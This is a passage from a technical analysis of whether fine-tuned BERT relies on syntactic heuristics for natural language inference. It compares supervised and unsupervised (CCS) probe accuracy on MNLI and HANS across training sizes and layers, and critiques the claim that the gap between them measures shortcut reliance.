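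They chose the CLS vector because CCS did best with it. They write that the mean of all tokens gave the highest LR scores, but in their detailed results it only equalled the CLS vector, and the last token did better than both in the model trained on 8,000 pairs.

All comparisons between models use layer 23, although CCS peaked slightly earlier. Using the same layer makes the models easier to compare, but layer 23 is not the best for every model. In the model trained on 8,000 pairs, for example, LR reached 73% on MNLI at layer 23 and 80% at the layers on either side.

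### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

The table shows accuracy at layer 23 for every training set. The figures for BERT without fine-tuning come from the researchers' description of their results, and the others from the averages of the five runs. The gap is in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning data | LR on MNLI | LR on HANS | LR gap | CCS on MNLI | CCS on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | −2 | just above 50% | just above 50% |
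| 25 MNLI pairs | 59% | 67% | −8 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 58% | 68% | −10 | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 71% | 70% | 1 | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 73% | 58% | 15 | 70% | 51% |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 86% | 72% | 14 | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 83% | 83% | 0 | 84% | 65% |

LR did about equally well on both datasets when BERT had not been fine-tuned. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux reason that if BERT already used the heuristics as a rule for NLI, the score on HANS should be lower, because the heuristics fail there. But they note that scores around 60% might only mean that the vectors contain little information relevant to NLI, in which case neither dataset could show much about whether BERT uses the heuristics.

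They therefore repeated the test with DeBERTa, a later encoder, again without fine-tuning it. LR reached 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS. CCS also scored about the same on both datasets, with HANS slightly ahead. DeBERTa's vectors were more informative than BERT's but gave the same result, and the researchers concluded that there is no evidence that models adopt the heuristics during pretraining.

Fine-tuning on 25 or 100 MNLI pairs did not change LR's accuracy on MNLI but raised its accuracy on HANS by six or seven points. Accuracy on MNLI first rose with 1,000 pairs, when LR did almost equally well on both datasets. With 8,000 pairs, accuracy on HANS fell from 70% to 58%, while accuracy on MNLI rose by two points.

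The researchers did not expect this fall and say it is hard to explain. It recurred whenever they repeated the experiment, but it was smaller at other layers, such as layer 24. With 16,000 pairs, accuracy on HANS recovered to 72%, the highest of any model fine-tuned on MNLI alone. Accuracy on MNLI rose by almost as much, to 86%, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

LR's accuracy varies fairly little between runs. The five runs for the 16,000-pair model range from 85% to 88% on MNLI and from 66% to 75% on HANS. For the 8,000-pair model, the ranges are 71% to 74% and 57% to 60%. For both models, every MNLI run was more accurate than every HANS run.

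CCS first rose clearly above chance on MNLI with 1,000 training pairs, which is also when LR first improved on MNLI. On HANS, the average accuracy of CCS stayed close to chance, between 51% and 53%, for all the models fine-tuned on MNLI alone, and no single run exceeded 55%. The gap between MNLI and HANS therefore appeared with fewer training pairs under CCS than under LR. After 1,000 pairs, CCS was already 16 points more accurate on MNLI than on HANS, while the difference for LR was one point. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux rely on the LR results when they say that the shortcuts begin to emerge with more than 1,000 pairs.

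CCS was also much less stable than LR on MNLI. These are the five runs behind its averages:

| Fine-tuning data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 66% | 69% | 68% | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 70% | 72% | 58% | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 76% | 54% | 88% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Mixed set | 81% | 88% | 85% | 87% | 81% | 84% |

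CCS averaged 65% on the 16,000-pair model, but that average describes none of the runs well. Three were close to chance, while one reached 88%, matching the best LR run on the same model. The vectors at layer 23 evidently contain a direction that CCS can use to separate MNLI's labels, but CCS often fails to find it.

### The model trained on both datasets

The mixed set tests whether the gap depends on BERT's fine-tuning data. If BERT learns the heuristics because they nearly always work in MNLI, adding training pairs on which they fail should reduce its reliance on them and shrink the gap.

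For LR the gap disappeared, with 83% on both datasets. (The paper's discussion gives 85% for HANS, but the five runs average 83%.) Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that this model does not use the heuristics as its main decision rule.

Training on the HANS pairs did not greatly reduce accuracy on MNLI. LR scored 83% there, compared with 86% for the model that had seen twice as many MNLI pairs and 73% for the model that had seen the same number. The comparison with the 73% model exaggerates the benefit of the HANS pairs, because accuracy in that 8,000-pair model dips at layer 23.

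CCS's score on HANS rose from 51% to 65% (62% in the running text), while its score on MNLI reached 84%. CCS therefore still showed a gap of about 19 points between the datasets in a model where LR found none. The researchers nevertheless count the rise as support for their use of CCS. Because CCS can exceed chance on HANS, they attribute its low scores elsewhere to the models' reliance on the heuristics, not to an inability of CCS to handle such sentences.

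They recommend fine-tuning on varied data that includes examples on which simple heuristics fail. On HANS, both probes (LR and CCS) and the model's own answers scored substantially higher for the mixed model than for models fine-tuned only on MNLI.

### Results by layer

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux also trained both probes at each of the 24 layers. In the 8,000-pair and 16,000-pair models, scores stayed low before layer 20. They describe all scores in the first 19 layers as under 60%, but LR on MNLI reached 61% at layer 19 in both models and at three earlier layers in the 16,000-pair model. CCS scored between 51% and 55% at all 19 layers on both datasets.

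In the earliest layers, LR scored higher on HANS than on MNLI, by one to six points through layer 10 in the 8,000-pair model and by three to six points through layer 9 in the other. At the first layer, LR scored 49% and 50% on MNLI in the two models, and 53% and 54% on HANS. The researchers infer that HANS examples are easier to classify before the later layers build the decision rule that BERT learned from MNLI.

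The main changes came in the last five layers.

| Layer | LR on MNLI | LR on HANS | LR gap | CCS on MNLI | CCS on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8,000 MNLI pairs** | | | | | |
| 19 | 61% | 55% | 6 | 52% | 51% |
| 20 | 68% | 51% | 17 | 56% | 51% |
| 21 | 76% | 59% | 17 | 70% | 52% |
| 22 | 80% | 61% | 19 | 68% | 53% |
| 23 | 73% | 58% | 15 | 70% | 51% |
| 24 | 80% | 64% | 16 | 66% | 51% |
| **16,000 MNLI pairs** | | | | | |
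| 19 | 61% | 57% | 4 | 52% | 53% |
| 20 | 77% | 53% | 24 | 79% | 51% |
| 21 | 84% | 57% | 27 | 81% | 52% |
| 22 | 85% | 69% | 16 | 59% | 52% |
| 23 | 86% | 72% | 14 | 65% | 51% |
| 24 | 85% | 67% | 18 | 61% | 52% |

In the 16,000-pair model, the gap between MNLI and HANS opens abruptly at layer 20. From layer 19 to layer 20, LR rises by 16 points on MNLI and falls by four on HANS, while CCS rises by 27 points on MNLI. The 8,000-pair model changes in the same direction but more gradually. CCS on HANS remains at chance in every layer of both models.

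Some comparisons between training sizes depend on the layer. At layer 23 the LR gap is almost the same for 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, but at layer 21 it grows from 17 to 27 points. The CCS score on MNLI falls from 70% to 65% at layer 23 but rises from 70% to 81% at layer 21. LR's accuracy on HANS recovers with more training data only in the last three layers. At layer 21, it is 59% with 8,000 pairs and 57% with 16,000.

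In the 16,000-pair model, CCS on MNLI drops from 81% to 59% between layers 21 and 22, although LR on MNLI stays above 80%. Between the same layers, LR on HANS rises from 57% to 69%, so a direction that separates HANS's labels becomes much easier to find. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux find the drop in CCS surprising and suggest that the deeper layers may have adapted to MNLI through heuristic cues, which would make it harder to tell true inputs from false ones. In their other models, CCS also stops improving around layer 22 but does not fall in the same way.

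The gap builds up over several layers and is largest before the last one. If the shortcut came only from copying the training labels at the output, the researchers would expect the gap to increase steadily up to the final layer. They conclude that layers close to the output contribute most to the heuristics, but that the reliance on these heuristics is "not exclusively output-driven".

They explain the different peaks of the two probes in a similar way. LR can use any pattern that predicts the label, even one with little structure. CCS needs the vectors for "yes" and "no" to be logically consistent, and this consistency may be stronger in slightly earlier layers, before task-specific patterns dominate.

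The concentration of changes near the output fits earlier work on fine-tuning. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, though the extent depends on the task. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing, which requires identifying the grammatical links between words, reconfigured most of the model, whereas MNLI appeared to involve much shallower processing. They also found that fine-tuning changes the representations of out-of-domain sentences less than those of in-domain sentences, which might by itself limit the improvement on HANS.

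The top layers keep some of their earlier organization after fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) compared each layer of BERT-base with its pretrained original during fine-tuning. Even in the higher layers, the spatial arrangement of the representations correlated with the original at more than 0.5. Merchant and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget the linguistic information it had already learned.

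The mixed model shows no LR gap in its last three layers, but a small one at layer 21. Its CCS scores on HANS are much higher than those of the models trained on MNLI alone, but still well below its own scores on MNLI.

### The model's own answers

A probe can be right about an example that the model gets wrong. To see how often this might happen, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux compared the probe scores at layer 23 with the fine-tuned models' own accuracy. They plot the models' accuracy but don't list exact values.

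As the training set grew, the models' answers improved steadily on MNLI but only marginally on HANS, where they stayed around chance. The difference between the two datasets therefore increased, more clearly for the models' answers than for LR. The researchers take the chance-level accuracy on HANS to mean that the models rely fully on the heuristics as their main decision rule.

LR on HANS does not follow this pattern. In the 16,000-pair model, its accuracy is 72%, about 20 points higher than that of the model's own answers and 11 points higher than LR reaches in BERT without fine-tuning. LR on MNLI gained 27 points over the same range of training. Fine-tuning on MNLI thus made HANS somewhat easier for a supervised probe to classify but hardly improved the model's own answers.

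On HANS, the CCS results resemble the model's answers, not the LR results. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux therefore suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts even more than the LR scores imply. They also acknowledge that LR, as the supervised probe, can learn from labels, which could be critical to interpreting its scores. They describe LR on HANS as "reconstructing underlying knowledge" that may be present in the hidden layers without showing up in the output.

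### What the researchers conclude

The first of Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's three conclusions is that the syntactic heuristics "are absent in pretrained models". Their evidence is that, before fine-tuning, neither BERT nor DeBERTa did worse on HANS than on MNLI. They find the conclusion plausible because pretraining uses large and diverse text and does not reward learning a rule specific to one dataset.

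The heuristics emerge with fine-tuning and develop as the training set grows, and some layers near the output contribute more than others. Because the LR gap appears while accuracy on MNLI is rising, the researchers attribute much of the improvement to a decision rule based on the shortcuts.

Finally, they conclude that even when BERT answers by the syntactic heuristics, its internal knowledge is "not entirely overridden" by them. They say that fine-tuning on MNLI suppresses BERT's ability to answer HANS examples, but that certain layers still hold some of the information needed, which a supervised probe can use. They see getting the model to use this information as a practical challenge and call for research into the mechanisms involved.

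They also present the combination of methods as a separate contribution. They argue that comparing supervised probing, unsupervised probing and the model's answers is less risky than relying on any one of them, since each has weaknesses.

### The limits they name

The study covers one main model, one fine-tuning dataset and one adversarial test set. The researchers think larger models might also rely on shallow heuristics, but testing this would require adapting the probing to those models' architecture, number of layers and pretraining.

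Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux updated all of BERT's weights during fine-tuning. They did not test methods that train only a small number of added weights, such as adapter modules (small networks inserted between the existing layers). Models fine-tuned that way might learn different or weaker shortcuts.

Each HANS score combines results for the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics, so the 72% for LR could reflect similar accuracy across the test set, or high accuracy on some kinds of sentence and chance accuracy on others.

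## Does the gap between MNLI and HANS probe scores measure reliance on shortcuts?

The LR gap is an unreliable measure of shortcut reliance, although it changes with fine-tuning much as such a measure should. It can be large in a model that uses no heuristics, and zero or negative in a model that depends on them. This is mainly because the heuristics predict the same label for every HANS pair, so a probe trained on HANS cannot use that prediction to tell the pairs apart.

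### The argument and its best defence

Written out in full, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's argument that the LR gap measures reliance on the heuristics is:

- The heuristics give wrong answers on HANS.
- A probe's accuracy on a dataset shows how well the model's vectors represent the right answers.
- If the vectors represent the right answers less well on HANS than on MNLI, the heuristics are the cause.
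- A larger gap therefore means more reliance on the heuristics.

HANS may simply be harder to probe. The best evidence against this explanation is that the gap changed while the sentences stayed the same. Before fine-tuning, LR was slightly more accurate on HANS. The gap opened after fine-tuning on thousands of MNLI pairs and closed when HANS pairs made up half of the training data. The probe is also trained on HANS labels and can use any linear pattern in the vectors, so it should have detected a general feature for entailment if BERT had learned one. The most direct support for the argument is that LR's accuracy on HANS fell from 70% to 58% between 1,000 and 8,000 training pairs, which means that some information LR could extract from the vectors became harder to extract as BERT learned MNLI.

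This defence shows that fine-tuning on MNLI helps the probe more on MNLI than on HANS, but it doesn't show that the heuristics cause this difference. The other premises also need qualifying.

The heuristics give wrong answers on only half of HANS, so a model that follows them should score higher on the other half. A single accuracy figure hides this difference. LR's 72% in the 16,000-pair model could be 72% on each half, or 95% on the entailed half and 49% on the other, and only the second split would suggest a bias towards entailment.

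A probe's accuracy depends on more than what the model represents. If Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux gave LR both vectors of each contrast pair, as Burns and colleagues did, their probe had more weights (2,048) than training examples (fewer than 2,000). Its accuracy is then a lower limit on what a linear boundary could achieve, and the shortfall may differ between the datasets. Accuracy also depends on which vector is probed. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that fine-tuning rarely raised probe accuracy above what the pretrained model reached with a good pooling method, and concluded that changes in probe accuracy do not come only from changes in what a model encodes. Part of LR's rise on MNLI may reflect information moving into the CLS vector from other tokens.

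### What the heuristics' verdict alone would produce

Suppose that the CLS vector contains nothing about a sentence pair except the verdict of the lexical overlap heuristic. Let $v$ be 1 if the heuristic predicts entailment and 0 if it does not, $u$ the direction that encodes the verdict, and $c$ a constant vector:

$$h = c + v\,u$$

Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so $v = 1$ for all 30,000 pairs and every pair has the vector $c + u$. LR must give them all the same probability of entailment. Since half of the pairs are entailed, its accuracy is 50%.

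CCS also ends at chance. Suppose that the model represents whether the answer in the prompt agrees with the heuristic's verdict. On HANS, "yes" always agrees and "no" never does, so with constant vectors $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the two answer words, every contrast pair has the vectors

$$h^+ = a^+ + u, \qquad h^- = a^- - u$$

These are also the means of the two groups. Subtracting the means leaves zero for every input, and the probe's final answer is

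$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b) + 1 - \sigma(b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for any value of $b$. The subtraction is meant to remove the answer word, but it removes a constant verdict along with it. Real vectors also vary in ways unrelated to the label, so CCS would give arbitrary answers and be right about half the time. Keeping the better of the two ways of assigning "true" and "false" would raise its reported score slightly, to about 51.3% on 1,000 test questions.

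The narrower heuristics lead to the same result. The constituent heuristic predicts entailment for only a third of HANS, so its predictions vary across the dataset. But each third contains equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, so knowing its prediction for a pair still gives an accuracy of 50%.

In the 16,000-pair model, CCS scored 51% on HANS, as this derivation predicts, but LR scored 72%. The vectors must therefore contain something other than the model's verdict that correlates with the correct label. This could be syntactic information or just traces of the templates that generated the pairs.

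The CCS result fits the derivation but is weak evidence for it. CCS was already near chance on HANS before any fine-tuning, so its accuracy there did not fall when the heuristics supposedly appeared. In the models fine-tuned only on MNLI, the CCS gap is roughly the CCS score on MNLI minus a constant of about 51 points, so it would also grow if CCS merely started to work on MNLI.

The closest match for LR is at layer 20, where its accuracy on HANS drops to 51% in the 8,000-pair model and 53% in the 16,000-pair model. At that layer, the CLS vector may contain little about HANS pairs beyond a prediction that is the same for all of them. But LR's accuracy recovers by layer 22. The CLS vector can draw on the other tokens' vectors at every layer, so the model probably still had the information at layer 20.

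### Why the gap can point the wrong way

Real vectors contain other information as well as the verdict. If $r$ stands for all of it, the probe computes

$$w \cdot (c + v\,u + r) + b = w \cdot r + \big[w \cdot (c + u) + b\big]$$

for a HANS pair, where $v = 1$. The part in square brackets is the same for every pair, so it only shifts the constant. LR's accuracy on HANS depends entirely on $r$, the information that is not the heuristic's verdict. A model that answers purely by the heuristic can still score 100% if $r$ happens to contain the right answer. A model that never uses the heuristic will score 50% if $r$ says nothing about it.

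The argument from the gap therefore depends on the further assumption that a model relying on the heuristics loses other useful information or never develops it. Delbari and Pilehvar report results that contradict this assumption. Their BERT-base models, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, were right on 97.7% of the entailed half of HANS and 32.4% of the other half, much as expected of models that rely on the heuristics. But a linear probe reached 82.4% on MNLI and 95.6% on HANS, a gap of −13 points. The probe score also did not follow the models' behaviour across runs. Two runs with overall HANS accuracies of 67.6% and 52.8% had probe accuracies of 95.5% and 95.0%.

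The two studies differ in model size, fine-tuning data, prompts and apparently the number of examples for the probe, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone why their gaps have opposite signs. But a measure of reliance on shortcuts should not change sign between models that make the same kind of mistake.

The MNLI score has a similar problem. MNLI's training set has about 262,000 entailment and contradiction pairs, roughly half of each. The lexical overlap heuristic applies to 2,419 of these pairs and is right on 2,158. Answering "entailment" for those 2,419 pairs and "contradiction" for the rest would be about 51% accurate. If a model's vectors encoded only whether the heuristic applies, the gap would be about one point, even though the model would have nothing else to rely on.

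A graded overlap rule would do better on MNLI and could produce a larger gap, but something other than the exact heuristic must account for nearly all of LR's 86% on MNLI. The calculation also weakens the conclusion that the heuristics are absent before fine-tuning. Pretrained BERT showed no LR gap, but vectors containing only the exact heuristic's output wouldn't show one either.

### How the claims fit the numbers

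Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that fine-tuning on larger datasets leads to greater reliance on the heuristics. The LR gap clearly grows between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs, but whether it grows after that depends on the layer. Between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, it grows by 10 points at layer 21 but shrinks by 1 point at layer 23. Averaged over the last five layers, it rises only from about 17 to 20 points.

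The nearly equal gaps at layer 23 in the 8,000-pair and 16,000-pair models also arise in different ways, which can't be seen from the gaps alone. The probe is much worse at classifying HANS in the 8,000-pair model than in the 1,000-pair model, which could be a sign that a shortcut has displaced other information. In the 16,000-pair model, it is slightly better at HANS and much better at MNLI than in the 1,000-pair model.

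The fall and recovery on HANS might also be specific to individual models. There appears to be only one model for each training size, and McCoy and colleagues found that HANS accuracy varies widely between fine-tuning runs. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux repeated their experiments, which would answer this concern if they fine-tuned BERT again each time. Delbari and Pilehvar's two runs also differed little in probe accuracy, which suggests that probe scores may vary less than the models' answers.

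CCS gives an odd result for the model fine-tuned on both datasets, with a gap of 19 points where LR has none. The CCS gap is about the same in the 8,000-pair model and smaller, at 14 points, in the 16,000-pair model. If it measured how strongly a model encodes the heuristics, this would mean that adding 8,000 HANS pairs to the training data did nothing to weaken them. More likely, the gap is large because CCS works so well on MNLI in this model.

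Even the 14-point CCS gap is uncertain. The five MNLI runs behind it vary so much that a rough 95% confidence interval for their mean is 45% to 85%. We cannot conclude from these runs that the CCS gap shrank between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, or even that the 16,000-pair model has a gap on average.

### Sentences unlike the training data

Apart from the failure of the heuristics, HANS also differs from MNLI in that its sentences are short, come from templates and use a small vocabulary. Delbari and Pilehvar plotted BERT's vectors before fine-tuning and found that MNLI and HANS already lay in different regions. They suggest that fine-tuning arranges the MNLI region well because it penalizes errors there. Fine-tuning doesn't penalize a poor arrangement elsewhere, so HANS pairs can end up on the wrong side of the classifier head's boundary.

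They also tested whether word overlap was the cause. They sorted MNLI's training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of overlapping words and kept equal numbers of the three labels in each bin, so that overlap no longer predicted the label. A BERT model fine-tuned on the remaining 235,000 pairs was right on 48.8% of the non-entailed half of HANS, up from 32.4%, but its accuracy on the entailed half fell from 97.7% to 79.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.9%.

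The balanced data made the model less inclined to answer "entailment" but no better at telling the two halves apart. The correlation between overlap and entailment therefore explains part of the bias, but not the model's failure to distinguish the halves. The experiment tests the subsequence and constituent heuristics less thoroughly, because the balancing ignored word order.

The unfamiliarity of HANS sentences explains the model's wrong answers better than it explains the LR gap, because a new probe trained on HANS can fit its boundary to the HANS vectors. Such a probe was very accurate on Delbari and Pilehvar's models. Unfamiliarity can explain the gap only if fine-tuning also separates the labels less well outside the MNLI region. That is plausible for a model fine-tuned on 8,000 or 16,000 pairs, and it could happen without the model using a heuristic.

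### The missing neutral label

A model fine-tuned only on entailment and contradiction pairs, like those in Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's MNLI samples, can get every training pair right by judging whether the two sentences could both be true. This strategy is not a syntactic shortcut, and it may require fully understanding both sentences. But it gives the wrong answer on neutral pairs, because a neutral hypothesis is compatible with its premise.

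HANS does not mark which of its non-entailed pairs are neutral, as *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* (2022) also notes. McCoy and colleagues list a template and an example for each of the 15 non-entailed subcases, and on a strict reading all 15 are neutral. These examples come from the three parts of HANS:

| Part of HANS | Premise | Hypothesis | Why the pair is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
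| Lexical overlap | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." | "The doctors saw the manager." | The doctors may have seen the manager too. |
| Subsequence | "The managers near the scientist resigned." | "The scientist resigned." | The scientist may have resigned as well. |
| Constituent | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker." | "The lawyer saw the banker." | The tourists may be right. |
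| Constituent | "Probably the artists saw the authors." | "The artists saw the authors." | The premise makes this likely but not certain. |

Swaps and passives, such as the pair about the pupil and the teacher, come closest to contradiction. Even if we count those two subcases as contradictions, the other 13 of the 15 are still neutral.

A model that judges compatibility perfectly would therefore call every HANS pair compatible on a strict reading. This is another constant verdict, so the earlier derivation applies to it unchanged. Whether the vectors contain only the lexical overlap verdict or only the compatibility verdict, LR and CCS end up at chance on HANS. The difference is in the size of the gap, because compatibility separates entailment from contradiction in MNLI and the exact heuristic barely does:

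| What the vectors contain | LR on MNLI | LR on HANS | LR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lexical overlap verdict | about 51% | 50% | about 1 point |
| Only whether both sentences could be true | up to 100% | 50% | up to 50 points |
| The overlap verdict and, separately, the right answer | up to 100% | up to 100% | about 0 |

The missing label can also explain why the gap closed in the model fine-tuned on both datasets. That model's training data included non-entailed HANS pairs, which are compatible sentences labeled "non-entailment". The MNLI sample had no such pairs.

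There is good evidence that models can fail on HANS in the way the heuristics predict even when they are trained on neutral pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, and it was right on only 4% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 2% of the subsequence pairs and 20% of the constituent pairs. This result doesn't show how much of the gap in Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's models comes from heuristics and how much from the missing neutral label.

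Another comparison suggests that the choice between removing and merging neutral pairs matters. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) removed them from MNLI for its main experiments, but found a better relationship between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on out-of-distribution data when it merged them with the contradictions. Repeating the BERT experiment with merged labels, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for CCS, would show how much of the gap remains.

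### Another feature in the CCS probe

CCS may also score at chance on HANS because it finds something other than entailment. Since HANS comes from 30 templates, grammatical constructions probably account for much of the variation in its vectors. Passives, conjunctions, relative clauses and prepositional phrases all occur with both labels in the lexical overlap part. If the appended answer affects the vectors of passive sentences differently from those of other sentences, for example, CCS could sort the pairs by whether they are passive, as it sorted film reviews by the word "Banana". Its accuracy would then be about 50%, because HANS is designed so that such constructions predict the label poorly.

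Unlucky starting weights are a less likely cause of the low HANS scores. On the 16,000-pair model, three of the five MNLI runs stayed near chance. If HANS runs failed at that rate, all five would fail only about 8% of the time. On the 8,000-pair model, four of the five MNLI runs reached at least 70%, yet no HANS run exceeded 54%. The low HANS scores need a more systematic explanation, such as a competing feature or a label that is hard to find without supervision.

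The model fine-tuned on both datasets has a higher CCS score on HANS, but this doesn't show whether the gap measures reliance on shortcuts. Fine-tuning on HANS's labels would have made them more prominent in the model's representations, regardless of what had hidden them before.

Analyzing several directions could test for competing features. When Schouten and Bloem took the differences between paired Llama-2 vectors on SNLI, the first and third principal components each predicted the label with 77% accuracy, so more than one direction carried information about entailment. Researchers could compute such directions from BERT's HANS vectors and score each one against entailment, the type of construction and the part of HANS. If a construction dominated the first direction and entailment appeared in a later one, the CCS gap would reflect which feature is most prominent in HANS, and a shortcut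 would not be needed to explain it.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A transfer probe, trained on MNLI and applied to HANS, would test the argument more directly if the researcher measured its accuracy separately on the entailed and non-entailed halves. Unlike a probe trained on HANS, it cannot learn a new boundary that ignores the heuristics' predictions. It also gives each pair a score, $w \cdot h + b$, so the researcher can check whether entailed pairs generally score higher than non-entailed pairs even when both are on the same side of the boundary.

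| Accuracy on entailed half | Accuracy on non-entailed half | Do entailed pairs score higher? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Near 0% | No | The direction learned from MNLI gives HANS a constant verdict, as the heuristics predict. |
| Near 100% | Near 0% | Yes | The direction contains the right answer, but the boundary is in the wrong place for HANS. |
| High | High | Yes | The direction works on both datasets. If the model still answers wrongly, the problem arises after the probed layer. |
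| Near 50% | Near 50% | No | The direction doesn't carry over to HANS, and the heuristics don't explain why. |

If the probe uses contrast pairs, the researcher must subtract the MNLI group means from the HANS vectors, because subtracting HANS's own means would remove a verdict that is the same for every HANS example. That could turn the first result in the table into the last.

The first result would still be ambiguous, because a compatibility rule or a default answer for unfamiliar sentences could also produce it. Fine-tuning and probe training should therefore include neutral pairs. The researcher also needs control pairs with HANS's sentence patterns but less overlap, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" paired with "The banker visited the doctor". A probe that follows overlap should score this pair lower than the same first sentence paired with "The lawyer visited the doctor", while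 a probe that labels any short template sentence "entailment" should score the two pairs about the same.

Staying within MNLI also avoids the difference between the datasets. Singh compared models' accuracy on two sets of MNLI pairs, one where high overlap goes with entailment and low overlap with non-entailment, and a balanced one where overlap doesn't predict the label. A researcher could score a probe on the same two sets. Singh also found that a shortcut probes can read doesn't always hurt a model's accuracy much. In one experiment, 99% of the training reviews began with a speaker number that gave away whether the review was positive. Probes could easily read this cue from the vectors, but Google's Gemma 3 1B still classified 84.2% of reviews correctly without the cue.

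At the last layer, a transfer probe should closely resemble the model's classifier head and add little to the model's own answers. It is therefore most useful at earlier layers, where it could show at which layer a constant verdict first appears. The probe may also learn a shortcut from MNLI that the model does not use. Comparing the probe's errors with the model's on each sentence pair would help detect this.

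Delbari and Pilehvar's plots come closest to such a test. In their fine-tuned models, most HANS pairs lie in the region that the head labels "entailment", but the entailed and non-entailed pairs form separate groups within it. This resembles the second result in the table. However, Delbari and Pilehvar fitted their boundary to HANS, so its direction may differ from the one that separates the labels in MNLI.

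## Is the right answer still in the representation when the model gets it wrong?

The right answer is often still in the representation, at least in the sense that a linear probe can recover the correct labels from vectors the model misclassifies. The BERT models that Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned on MNLI got only 32.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but a linear boundary fitted to the same models' CLS vectors classified 95.6% of HANS correctly. They conclude that the encoder has learned to tell the two classes apart and that the classifier head fails to use this. Some of their other test sets support this explanation well, but the HANS result is ambiguous because a probe could also reach such a score by recognizing the sentence patterns that McCoy and colleagues used to generate the pairs.

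### Linear separability on seven test sets

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned the base-size encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on either MNLI or SNLI for five epochs, with five random seeds. They then fitted a linear probe to the last layer's CLS vectors for each test set and called the probe's accuracy the set's linear separability.

Besides MNLI and HANS, they used SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs that tests how word meanings combine, and four parts of the Stress Test collection. Three of these parts add an empty phrase to MNLI pairs. The word overlap part adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation part adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length part adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The fourth part tests numerical reasoning with pairs such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds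 of cement".

These are the results for BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI. The head's score on HANS is the average for the entailed and non-entailed halves.

| Test set | Labels | Classifier head | New linear boundary | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 84.4% | 82.4% | 48.0% |
| SICK | 3 | 56.4% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| HANS | 2 | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Stress Test: length | 3 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 47.7% |
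| Stress Test: negation | 3 | 56.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Stress Test: word overlap | 3 | 59.0% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| Stress Test: numerical reasoning | 3 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |

HANS and numerical reasoning are the easiest sets to separate with a new boundary, even though the head does badly on them. The head's accuracy is also a poor guide to separability across models. On the non-entailed HANS pairs, DistilBERT's head got 9.6% right and RoBERTa's got 50.1%, but separability was 91.1% for DistilBERT and 95.4% for RoBERTa.

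Delbari and Pilehvar infer that HANS is much easier for the encoder than MNLI. Part of that difference arises because a probe only has to choose between two labels on HANS.

As explained earlier, the researchers probably computed the shuffled scores on the same pairs they used to fit the boundary. They probably computed the scores with correct labels on different pairs, because on MNLI the new boundary is two points less accurate than the head, which would be odd if they had scored it on its own training pairs. If both inferences are right, the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but overfitting is unlikely to explain the 95.6%.

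### Four further tests

When Delbari and Pilehvar trained BERT on more of MNLI, from 5% to 100%, separability rose on both MNLI and HANS, along with the model's accuracy. Separability also rose during a single training run, which they checked every 500 steps. They take this as a sign that separability reflects what the model learns about the task. They do not report the separability of HANS before fine-tuning, so we cannot tell how much of the 95.6% was there from the start.

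Another test compared the two runs described above. Their HANS accuracy differed by about 15 points, but their separability was almost identical. The researchers attribute the known variation between runs to the head, whose random starting weights lead to different boundaries. A purely linear head trained to convergence on fixed vectors would reach the same boundary from any starting weights, because its loss has a single minimum. Their heads have a hidden layer, so the starting weights could matter. But this can only be part of the explanation, because the encoder's weights also change during fine-tuning and end up different in each run. Training several new heads on MNLI with one frozen encoder would show how much the head contributes.

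In the third test, BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI data balanced for word overlap. As reported above, this did not make BERT more accurate on HANS overall, and most HANS vectors stayed in the entailment region. The researchers conclude that overlap is not the main cause of the failure. However, balancing removed 40% of the training data, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.7% to 81.6%. The smaller training set may have hidden some of the benefit of balancing.

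The last test shows that separability is not always high. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on QQP, a standard dataset of question pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, and tested it on PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with high word overlap. BERT classified most PAWS pairs as paraphrases, although nearly half are not. A new linear boundary reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels.

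### The misaligned head

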